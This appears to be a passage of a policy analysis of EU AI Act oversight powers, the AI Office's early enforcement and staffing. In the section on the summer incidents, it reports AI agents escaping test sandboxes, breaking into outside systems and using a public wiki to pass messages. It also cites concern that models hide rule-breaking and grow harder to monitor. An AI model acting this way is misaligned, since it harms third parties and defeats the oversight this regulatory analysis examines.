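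Whether six months is short enough depends on how quickly the models improve. Suppose the examiners find that hospital defences would hold until a model became four times as capable on their tests. That margin would last a year if capability doubled every six months, but only six months if it doubled every three. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the examiners based their timetable on the earlier pace, they would return too late.

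Some events should prompt a new assessment at once, such as a serious incident, the theft of a model's files, or an update that lets the model act on a hospital's network instead of only answering questions. A drop in risk should also prompt one, because a restriction may no longer be proportionate once hospitals have repaired the flaws that the model can find.

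## Which review and surveillance powers does the AI Act already provide?

The AI Act already contains many of the powers proposed for the review bodies, but divides them among several authorities according to a product's legal category. The recruitment tool from the earlier examples is a high-risk AI system, which a national authority will usually supervise. The model in the hospital example is a general-purpose AI model, and only the AI Office may enforce the rules on such models. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Omnibus did not change the main corrective powers over AI systems, in Articles 79 and 82, or the powers over general-purpose models, in Articles 88 to 94.

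### Who checks a high-risk system before sale

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before its provider may place it on the market. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out this assessment itself. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only listed systems that can currently require an outside assessor are biometric ones, such as those that identify people remotely or infer their emotions. The maker of the recruitment tool therefore checks its own risk management, data and documentation, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and registers the tool in an EU database, all without needing an official's approval.

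An AI system inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, undergoes the assessment required by the law on that product. For many medical devices, a notified body must be involved, which is an independent testing organisation that a public authority has judged competent. The Omnibus clarifies that manufacturers do not need an outside assessor merely because their product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow official technical standards. They may still do so, but only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies already working under the product laws may assess AI for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028.

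These requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that starts selling its recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment.

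The Omnibus also removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The EU's AI Office is responsible for assessing high-risk systems before sale if they fall under its supervision and need an outside assessment. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. This rule will mainly affect biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is the closest the Act comes to official approval before sale, but the assessors only check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

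Some tests need official approval too. A provider that wants to try its recruitment tool on real applicants before selling it needs the national authority to approve its test plan, unless the trial takes place in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial scheme. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may normally go ahead. The authority can inspect the trial without warning and stop it after a serious incident. Drug companies need similar permission for human trials, but the AI Act's rules cover only high-risk systems, not laboratory tests of a general-purpose model. Joining a sandbox is voluntary for providers. Every Member State must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office create another for the systems it supervises.

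### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a high-risk system is on the market, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The original Act required the Commission to impose a template for the provider's monitoring plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights also counts, so the maker of the recruitment tool would have to file a report if the tool unlawfully discriminated against women.

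The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

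These reports provide weak early warning, because the definition covers only incidents that have caused harm or broken the law. If a human recruiter notices that the tool has wrongly rejected every woman on a list and corrects the error in time, the provider may have nothing to report, although a review body would want to know. Discrimination can also go unnoticed until someone compares thousands of decisions. Complaints may fill part of the gap, since anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority.

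### What national authorities can do

Each Member State must designate at least one market surveillance authority for AI and give it enough staff and money. Financial supervisors generally oversee high-risk AI in banks and insurance companies. Data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, oversee AI in policing, migration and the courts.

Providers must give these authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where the authorities need it for their work. An authority can get access to the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already tried other tests and checks or found them insufficient. A national equality body can read the documentation on the recruitment tool and, if the documents are not enough to show whether the tool discriminates, ask the authority to organise a test.

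The authority can also check a provider's decision to exempt its own tool from the high-risk category. If the authority disagrees, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its tool to avoid them.

Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as a product's potential to cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so the authority can evaluate a system before it harms anyone. But the evaluation tests whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market.

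A national ban can lead to restrictions across the EU. If neither another Member State nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the authorities in the other Member States must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. For practices the Act prohibits outright, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

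### When a system complies but is still dangerous

Article 82 provides the most precautionary of these powers. It applies when an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Suppose the recruitment tool has met every requirement, but a new study finds that it systematically underrates applicants who stutter in video interviews. The authority must then require the provider to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. The Commission reviews the national measure and decides whether it is justified.

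Article 82 thus separates safety from compliance, which matters because the dangers of AI may be unknown when legislators write the requirements. Unlike Article 79, however, it does not mention withdrawal or recall, so a provider could argue that the authority may only order changes. The authority could reply that the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also applies to AI systems. Under that regulation, authorities must have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that they cannot remove by other effective means.

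Article 82 also covers only high-risk systems, so an authority could not use it against an ordinary chatbot that complies with the Act but turns out to harm its users. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The authority therefore probably cannot use Article 82 against the recruitment tool before December 2027. Authorities can already use Article 79 against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

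### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

Under the original Act, the AI Office could monitor an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, including when one company developed the model and another in the same group developed the system. The AI Office also becomes the only supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

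Two almost identical recruitment tools can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a tool that a company builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a similar tool that another company builds on the same model under licence. National authorities usually still supervise the employers who use either tool.

The split should prevent 27 countries from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, but it may slow the response to a local problem. A national authority that suspects a tool under the AI Office's supervision can only ask the AI Office to investigate, and may wait up to four months to learn whether it will. If a national authority investigating a high-risk tool built on someone else's model cannot get the information it needs about the model, the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

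The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers to investigate the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can order a company to preserve documents, and recover the cost of their work if the company has broken the rules. The AI Office can enforce its orders with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

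These inspection powers apply to AI systems, and Articles 88 to 94 contain no equivalent for general-purpose models. Leading companies sell chatbots built on their own models, so inspecting a chatbot may also produce evidence about the model. The AI Office may use that evidence for any purpose of the AI Act, although a company could object if officials used the chatbot as a pretext for inspecting the model. Officials can enter premises only within the EU, and most leading laboratories are in the United States.

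### Who decides and who advises

Four EU-level bodies help apply the Act. The table lists them with the national authorities.

| Body | Members | Main tasks | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems | Yes, because its decisions are the Commission's |
| AI Board | One representative of each Member State, for three years, renewable once | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission, including on expert alerts | No |
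| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts chosen by the Commission | Warns of systemic risks, helps develop tests and advises on classification | No |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and academics, plus two EU agencies and three standards organisations | Gives the Board and the Commission technical advice | No |
| Market surveillance authorities | National officials | Supervise most AI systems | Yes, within their own country |

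The Board chooses its chair from the Member States' representatives. The AI Office has no vote, but it attends the Board's meetings, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

The Panel's experts must be independent of all AI providers, publish a declaration of interests and not take instructions from anyone. National authorities can also ask for their help, which partly answers the objection that every Member State would need to find its own experts. The Omnibus simplified the fees for this help. The Forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and meets at least twice a year.

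### One model, from monitoring to withdrawal

Suppose the model in the hospital example is now on sale and counts as a model with systemic risk. The AI Office then has a series of increasingly intrusive powers over it.

| Article | Power | Legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor the provider, including whether it follows the Code of Practice | No suspicion necessary |
| 90 | Look into an alert from the Scientific Panel | The Panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
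| 91 | Demand documents and information | The AI Office needs them to assess compliance, or the Panel needs them for its work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The documents are not enough to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93(1)(a) | Require steps to meet the general duties of all model providers | Necessary and appropriate |
| 93(1)(b) | Require the provider to reduce the risk | Necessary and appropriate, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
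| 93(1)(c) | Restrict the model's supply, or have it withdrawn or recalled | Necessary and appropriate |

Under Article 88, only the Commission may supervise model providers, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to act. Companies that have built products on a model can complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules.

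The Scientific Panel can issue an alert about an AI model before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. Under Article 90 of the Act, the Panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, but the risk must be concrete and identifiable. This low standard of proof suits a precautionary body. Tests in which a model broke into software used by hospitals in several countries would probably qualify, but a general fear that models are becoming too powerful would not. The Panel must set out the facts and its reasons, and may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. The Commission established the Panel through Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, adopted in March 2025, which also governs how the Panel issues alerts.

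An alert does not oblige the AI Office to act, but the Office may use its powers to assess the matter after informing the Board, which can give an opinion. If the Panel needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider.

Next, the AI Office can demand the provider's test results and safety documents. The request must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, and the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the documents do not show whether the provider complies with the Act, the Office can test the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the provider of a breach. Article 92 therefore permits a precautionary review of the hospital model once it is on the market.

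The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets examiners demand access to the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and the computers on which it runs. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. METR, by contrast, worked only from a company report in its October review of Anthropic.

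The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported this power because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. Switching off the logs makes this harder but does not stop a model from recognising a test on its own.

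The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, including members of the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many specialists in testing advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, so the Commission may have few candidates. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

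If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the AI Office can require the provider to reduce the risk. This condition is close to the *Pfizer* standard, which requires scientific grounds for concern but not proof of harm. It does not depend on a breach, so the AI Office could in principle act against a provider that had met all its duties. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

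Article 93 requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate, and does not expressly call for an evaluation. Read literally, it sets a looser condition for these measures, the harshest available, than for a duty to add safeguards. The courts would probably not accept a withdrawal on that basis alone, because the case law requires a scientific assessment and proportionality requires the AI Office to consider safeguards first. The Act calls all these measures "requests", but providers that ignore them can be fined.

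### Emergency orders

The preceding steps could take months, so the 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning the available evidence points to a breach. This second condition makes the emergency power less precautionary than Article 93, since the Commission could not use it against a provider that appeared to have met every duty.

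A provider might also challenge the emergency power itself. The Commission based its regulation on two provisions of the Act, which let it set out arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fine proceedings. Neither mentions orders to keep a model off the market. The Commission lost the *Artegodan* case on similar grounds, because it lacked the power to act. Here it could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so faster. That answer is plausible, but it would be safer for Parliament and the Council to put the emergency power in the Act.

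It is also uncertain whether such an order could stop a first release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. An order to stop supplying an existing model therefore has a firmer legal basis than an order never to release a new one.

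### The provider's rights and the maximum fine

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the general regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the company can challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand or, if the matter is too urgent for that, a chance to respond as soon as possible afterwards.

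Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules had allowed only 14 days. The provider receives all the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions but may not show them to the provider. Internal documents of the Scientific Panel and the AI Board stay confidential, so a provider might never learn how the experts decided to issue an alert. It would still see any evidence the Commission cited against it.

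A model provider can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, less than the €1 billion that the attack in the example would cost. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

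Small developers of general-purpose models face a disproportionately high maximum fine. If a company with €10 million in turnover breaks the rules on high-risk systems, the lower of the two limits applies and it pays at most €300,000. The rules on general-purpose models have no such exception for small companies, so the same company could in theory owe €15 million. The Commission would still have to set a proportionate fine.

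### What a new review body would add

The AI Office already has stronger powers than the agency that Stahl and colleagues designed. The Act also covers part of the foresight role that Stix proposed. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the high-risk list and the prohibitions, and the Board can advise it on both. The Commission can amend the high-risk list by delegated act, so adding a use to it does not always require a new law.

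The Act's oversight bodies have limited independence from the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which must both enforce the Act and promote the use of AI in Europe. The Commission also chooses the experts on the Panel and appoints most of the Forum's members. A separate body could publish an unwelcome finding about a company that the Commission hoped to attract to Europe. It could also be required to answer every expert alert within a fixed time, a duty the AI Office does not have. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of examiners.

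The Act does not generally require official approval before release, so the provider of the hospital model can put it on sale without the AI Office's permission.

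## What have the first months of enforcement shown about those powers?

In the four months after its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office publicly used only the power to demand information. Its most urgent questions concerned AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Several agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests by their developers. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such tests, and the AI Office has few people to investigate them.

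### The summer incidents

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. More cases became public in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists OpenAI's admission that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It also lists a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public store of software components. Researchers revealed that attack four months later.

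In a speech on 9 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson it drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more worried about training methods, which may give agents aims that nobody intended and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. EU officials could treat such an assessment as outside evidence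 under *Pfizer*.

### From the first questions to a possible investigation

Mätzler's date for the first information requests, 24 August, fits the Commission's account. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She asked how developers stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models. She also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

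Other questions concerned copyright. More than 30 companies received requests, but reports differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv linked that number to copyright, while a Reuters report, carried as Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), linked it to safety and security. Mätzler, who represents model providers, offers a plausible explanation: providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties.

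The Commission's tone sharpened in September. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki. Four days later a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen also reports that by then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

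A recall takes a product back from customers, so it would do little about a model that exists only in a laboratory. The threat of a recall matters more for the models that these companies already sell in the EU. To order one, the Commission would need evidence that those particular models were dangerous, and the answers to its questions could supply some of it.

At first the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. Virkkunen had explained in August that some providers had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October she said that both companies had received requests, as had several unnamed Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the two American companies'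 voluntary documents insufficient.

That change from voluntary to formal questions means a provider can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers leave gaps, the AI Office may also evaluate the model for compliance under Article 92, which gaps in voluntary documents would not entitle it to do.

In November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. The Scientific Panel helped write the questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

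By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. That would roughly match the pace of early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the duties of the largest platforms took effect in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but fined nobody in the first year. X received the first fine in December 2025, more than two years after the duties took effect, and companies release several generations of AI models in that time.

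### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This probably offers little protection to OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop models mainly to sell them. Article 2(8) is more useful to them because it excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. That work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

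Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He argued that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping during a test and that treating an escape as putting an agent into service would be a stretch. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises his argument and the Commission's reply.

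The Act's definitions support Scannell. Placing on the market requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplied an agent to Hugging Face in that way. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes unreleased prototypes. A company facing a fine could add that EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties, so judges should not extend the Act to a situation legislators overlooked.

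An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach also affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

It is a good argument for having some law that covers the escape, but a weaker one for applying the AI Act. If an experimental vaccine virus leaked, the laboratory could face prosecution or claims for damages even if the vaccine had never been put on sale. EU competition law covers some conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, but whether the AI Act applies depends mostly on whether someone has supplied a model or system there. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "impact on the EU market", but that definition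 helps determine which models are subject to the stricter duties and does not make an unreleased model count as released.

The exception for real-world testing seems to fit only in part, though it is more promising because the agents were on real companies' computers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI did not intend to test its models on Hugging Face. The exception would fit better if a developer deliberately gave an agent access to the open internet to see how it performed. Even then, the Act's detailed rules on real-world trials concern high-risk systems, so the AI Office would have to show which duty the developer of a general-purpose model had broken.

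The Commission has a much better case if the model was already on sale, because Article 2(8) excludes only testing "prior to" release. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol in the EU, the exclusion would not cover tests of it.

OpenAI might reply that it was testing a new version. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, and the provider's later changes count as part of the same model. If a company sells a model in March, trains it further in June to find security flaws, and the June version escapes during a test, the Commission would treat that version as already on the market. A model from a new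 pre-training run would be a new model, and the exclusion could still apply. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, however.

Virkkunen made a broader argument, telling Reuters that the Act covers the entire life cycle of AI models. Article 55 supports her, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about such a model before its release. These provisions would achieve little if everything before release were irrelevant.

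But both provisions concern general-purpose models, and the Act's definition leaves out prototypes. The provisions can be reconciled with that exclusion if a provider's duties take full effect at release and then require it to account for earlier events. On that reading, the AI Office could not penalise an escape on the day it happened, but once the provider released the model, the Office could ask about the escape and act if the provider had failed to deal with its causes. This would preserve the testing exclusion without letting providers ignore their own test results, though it would not help the organisations that the agent had already attacked.

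The precautionary principle would not settle the dispute, because it cannot give the AI Office power over activities that the legislators excluded.

The questions the AI Office sent in October and November are easier to defend than a fine would be. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and must manage their risks. If agents repeatedly escaped from a company's test environments, officials have good reason to ask whether it protects its commercial models any better. Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, as Punto Informatico points out. Signing does not extend the Act to activities it excludes, but the AI Office may check whether the companies keep their commitments.

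The Commission would also have difficulty fining companies for the summer incidents because of their timing. Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits criminal penalties heavier than those in force at the time of the offence, and a company could argue that this protection also covers large regulatory fines. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for a failure that continued after 2 August, such as weak security around a model on sale or a misleading answer to one of its requests.

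### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a powerful model for months without selling it to anyone. The exclusion for scientific research does not automatically cover such internal use, because writing a company's software or answering its emails is ordinary business. But it is not clear that a model used only inside an American company has been placed on the EU market.

Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the Commission also infers the converse, that a model counts as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. The table applies this reading to four uses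 of an unreleased model.

| Use of the model | Would the duties for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Researchers in California study how it behaves. | Almost certainly not, because this is research before release. |
| Staff use it to organise the company's own accounts. | Probably not, because the process is purely internal. |
| It checks every answer from a chatbot that the company sells in the EU. | Probably, because the chatbot depends on it. |
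| It chooses which applicants the company's Dublin office will interview. | Probably, because it affects the applicants' rights. |

A harder case is a model that writes most of the code for its successor. The successor will be a product, so the Commission could call the older model's work essential. The company could argue that its engineers would have built the same product without the model, only more slowly. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could not use its powers over general-purpose models to examine the older model, even if it were the company's most capable one.

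The recital's wording could also be read to mean that a company loses the exemption if its internal model escapes and harms people. If the model broke into a hospital in Portugal and exposed patients' records, for example, it would clearly have affected their rights. But the recital seems to be about the company's chosen use of the model, which did not include attacking hospitals. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain. The Commission would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk if it relied on this argument for a model that had never been on the market.

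This gives companies an incentive to keep dangerous models in-house. A company that releases such a model in the EU accepts evaluations, incident reports and a possible recall, while one that doesn't release it may avoid them. Keeping the model in-house protects the public from criminals who would have misused it, but the model could still escape or be stolen. Virkkunen said in her October interview that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but that advice addresses only part of the loss-of-control risk.

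The legislators could close the gap by making some duties apply when a model is trained or used internally, instead of when it is released. For any model above a certain capability, they might require secure test environments and prompt reports of escapes, without requiring approval for each experiment. They would also have to decide what connection with the EU brings a laboratory under the rules, since rules for every laboratory in the world would be hard to enforce from Brussels.

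### Forty people

Days before the enforcement powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff, according to Stan. By late September, the AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety, according to a New York Times report recounted by Uuk. The two figures may not cover the same staff, so they cannot be used to measure how fast the AI Office is hiring.

The research organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report that Christoph cites. That number covers all supervision of these models, not just the safety unit's work. If the AI Office had 40 such staff at the end of 2026, it would need to add 30 a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, but Christoph agrees that the AI Office has too few people for its mandate. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the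 Office's work by making it the only supervisor of many AI systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough examination of one model takes four people three months. If half of the 40 staff did nothing else, they could complete 20 examinations a year, enough to cover five leading companies that each released four important models a year. The other 20 people would have to handle more than 30 sets of replies, every incident report and complaint, the preparation of fines and any court case that followed. A single large investigation could use up the time meant for examining new models.

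The Commission has difficulty hiring even when it has the money. It pays staff on fixed grades and normally requires EU citizenship, while AI companies can offer specialists several times as much and recruit from anywhere. New posts also compete with other priorities in the EU budget. Uuk notes that staffing and budget constraints have slowed enforcement. The team that enforces the Digital Services Act had an easier start because it was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

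The AI Office has some help. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts contributed to the November questions, and ENISA's tests may provide technical evidence. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation. But experts who meet a few times a year cannot replace permanent staff, who must still decide what to ask them, check their work and defend the result in court.

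Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, criticised the Commission more broadly, saying its working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Uuk reports that he also complained about the Commission's neglect of the question of who pays for damage caused by AI. Other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

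Voss was asking whether the Commission was using the Act quickly enough, but the public statements by Virkkunen and Regnier describe what it allows. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act was not outdated, because it already required risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring. Regnier had said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. The series of requests that began three weeks after the powers took effect is a better answer to Voss, but by December the AI Office was still assessing replies about breaches from July and earlier.

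### Relying on what companies report

Much of what the AI Office knows comes from the companies. The open letter to the EU's heads of state and government, which Pour Demain helped write, criticises this reliance. It calls on the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports the letter's claim that this would benefit European companies too.

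Some declarations are easier to check than others. Suppose a company reports using 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model, just below the Act's threshold of 10^25, but actually used 1.2 × 10^25. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the declared training run would take 26 days and the real one about 35. An official who saw the chip bills would notice the nine extra days. The AI Office can demand such records from the provider, but its staff need to know which records to ask for and recognise a figure that is inconsistent with the declaration.

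Test results take more work to confirm, because an official usually has to run the tests again. The AI Office would need access to the model as well as documents, and it would have to choose which tests to repeat.

Incident reporting is the hardest to check, since officials may not know of an incident. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed its report on the Austrian wiki. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI may still have complied with the reporting rules, because it may have told the Commission before the public, or the wiki incident may not have met the legal definition of a serious incident.

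According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. They also said that leading laboratories had inadequate security and that more capable models tended to drift further from their designers' aims. This warning was not a formal alert under the Act. The attack on RubyGems supports the concern about reporting, at least to the public, because outside researchers revealed it four months later.

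The November request for every containment breach reduces one weakness of self-reporting, because the companies can no longer leave out cases they consider minor. They still write the answers, but they could be fined for a false one. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build products on these models. An engineer who knows about an unreported escape can now contact the Office directly, and officials can compare that account with the company's reply.

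## How would a new review fit with data protection, platform and product safety law?

Several EU laws besides the AI Act can require someone to assess an AI system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment when the use of personal data could seriously affect people. The Digital Services Act requires one from the largest online platforms and search engines, and product safety laws require one before goods such as medical devices go on sale. The AI Act will also require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

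| Assessment | What triggers it | Who performs it | Who checks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The national data protection authority, but only in some cases | Dangers that do not come from personal data |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act) | First use of certain high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers | The market surveillance authority receives the results | General-purpose models, and most private employers |
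| Systemic risk assessment (Digital Services Act) | Designation, after reaching 45 million monthly users in the EU | The platform or search engine | An outside auditor and the Commission | Smaller services, and how developers build their models |
| Conformity assessment (Medical Device Regulation) | A medical purpose intended by the manufacturer | The manufacturer | A notified body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices | Medical uses that the manufacturer did not intend |

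### Personal data

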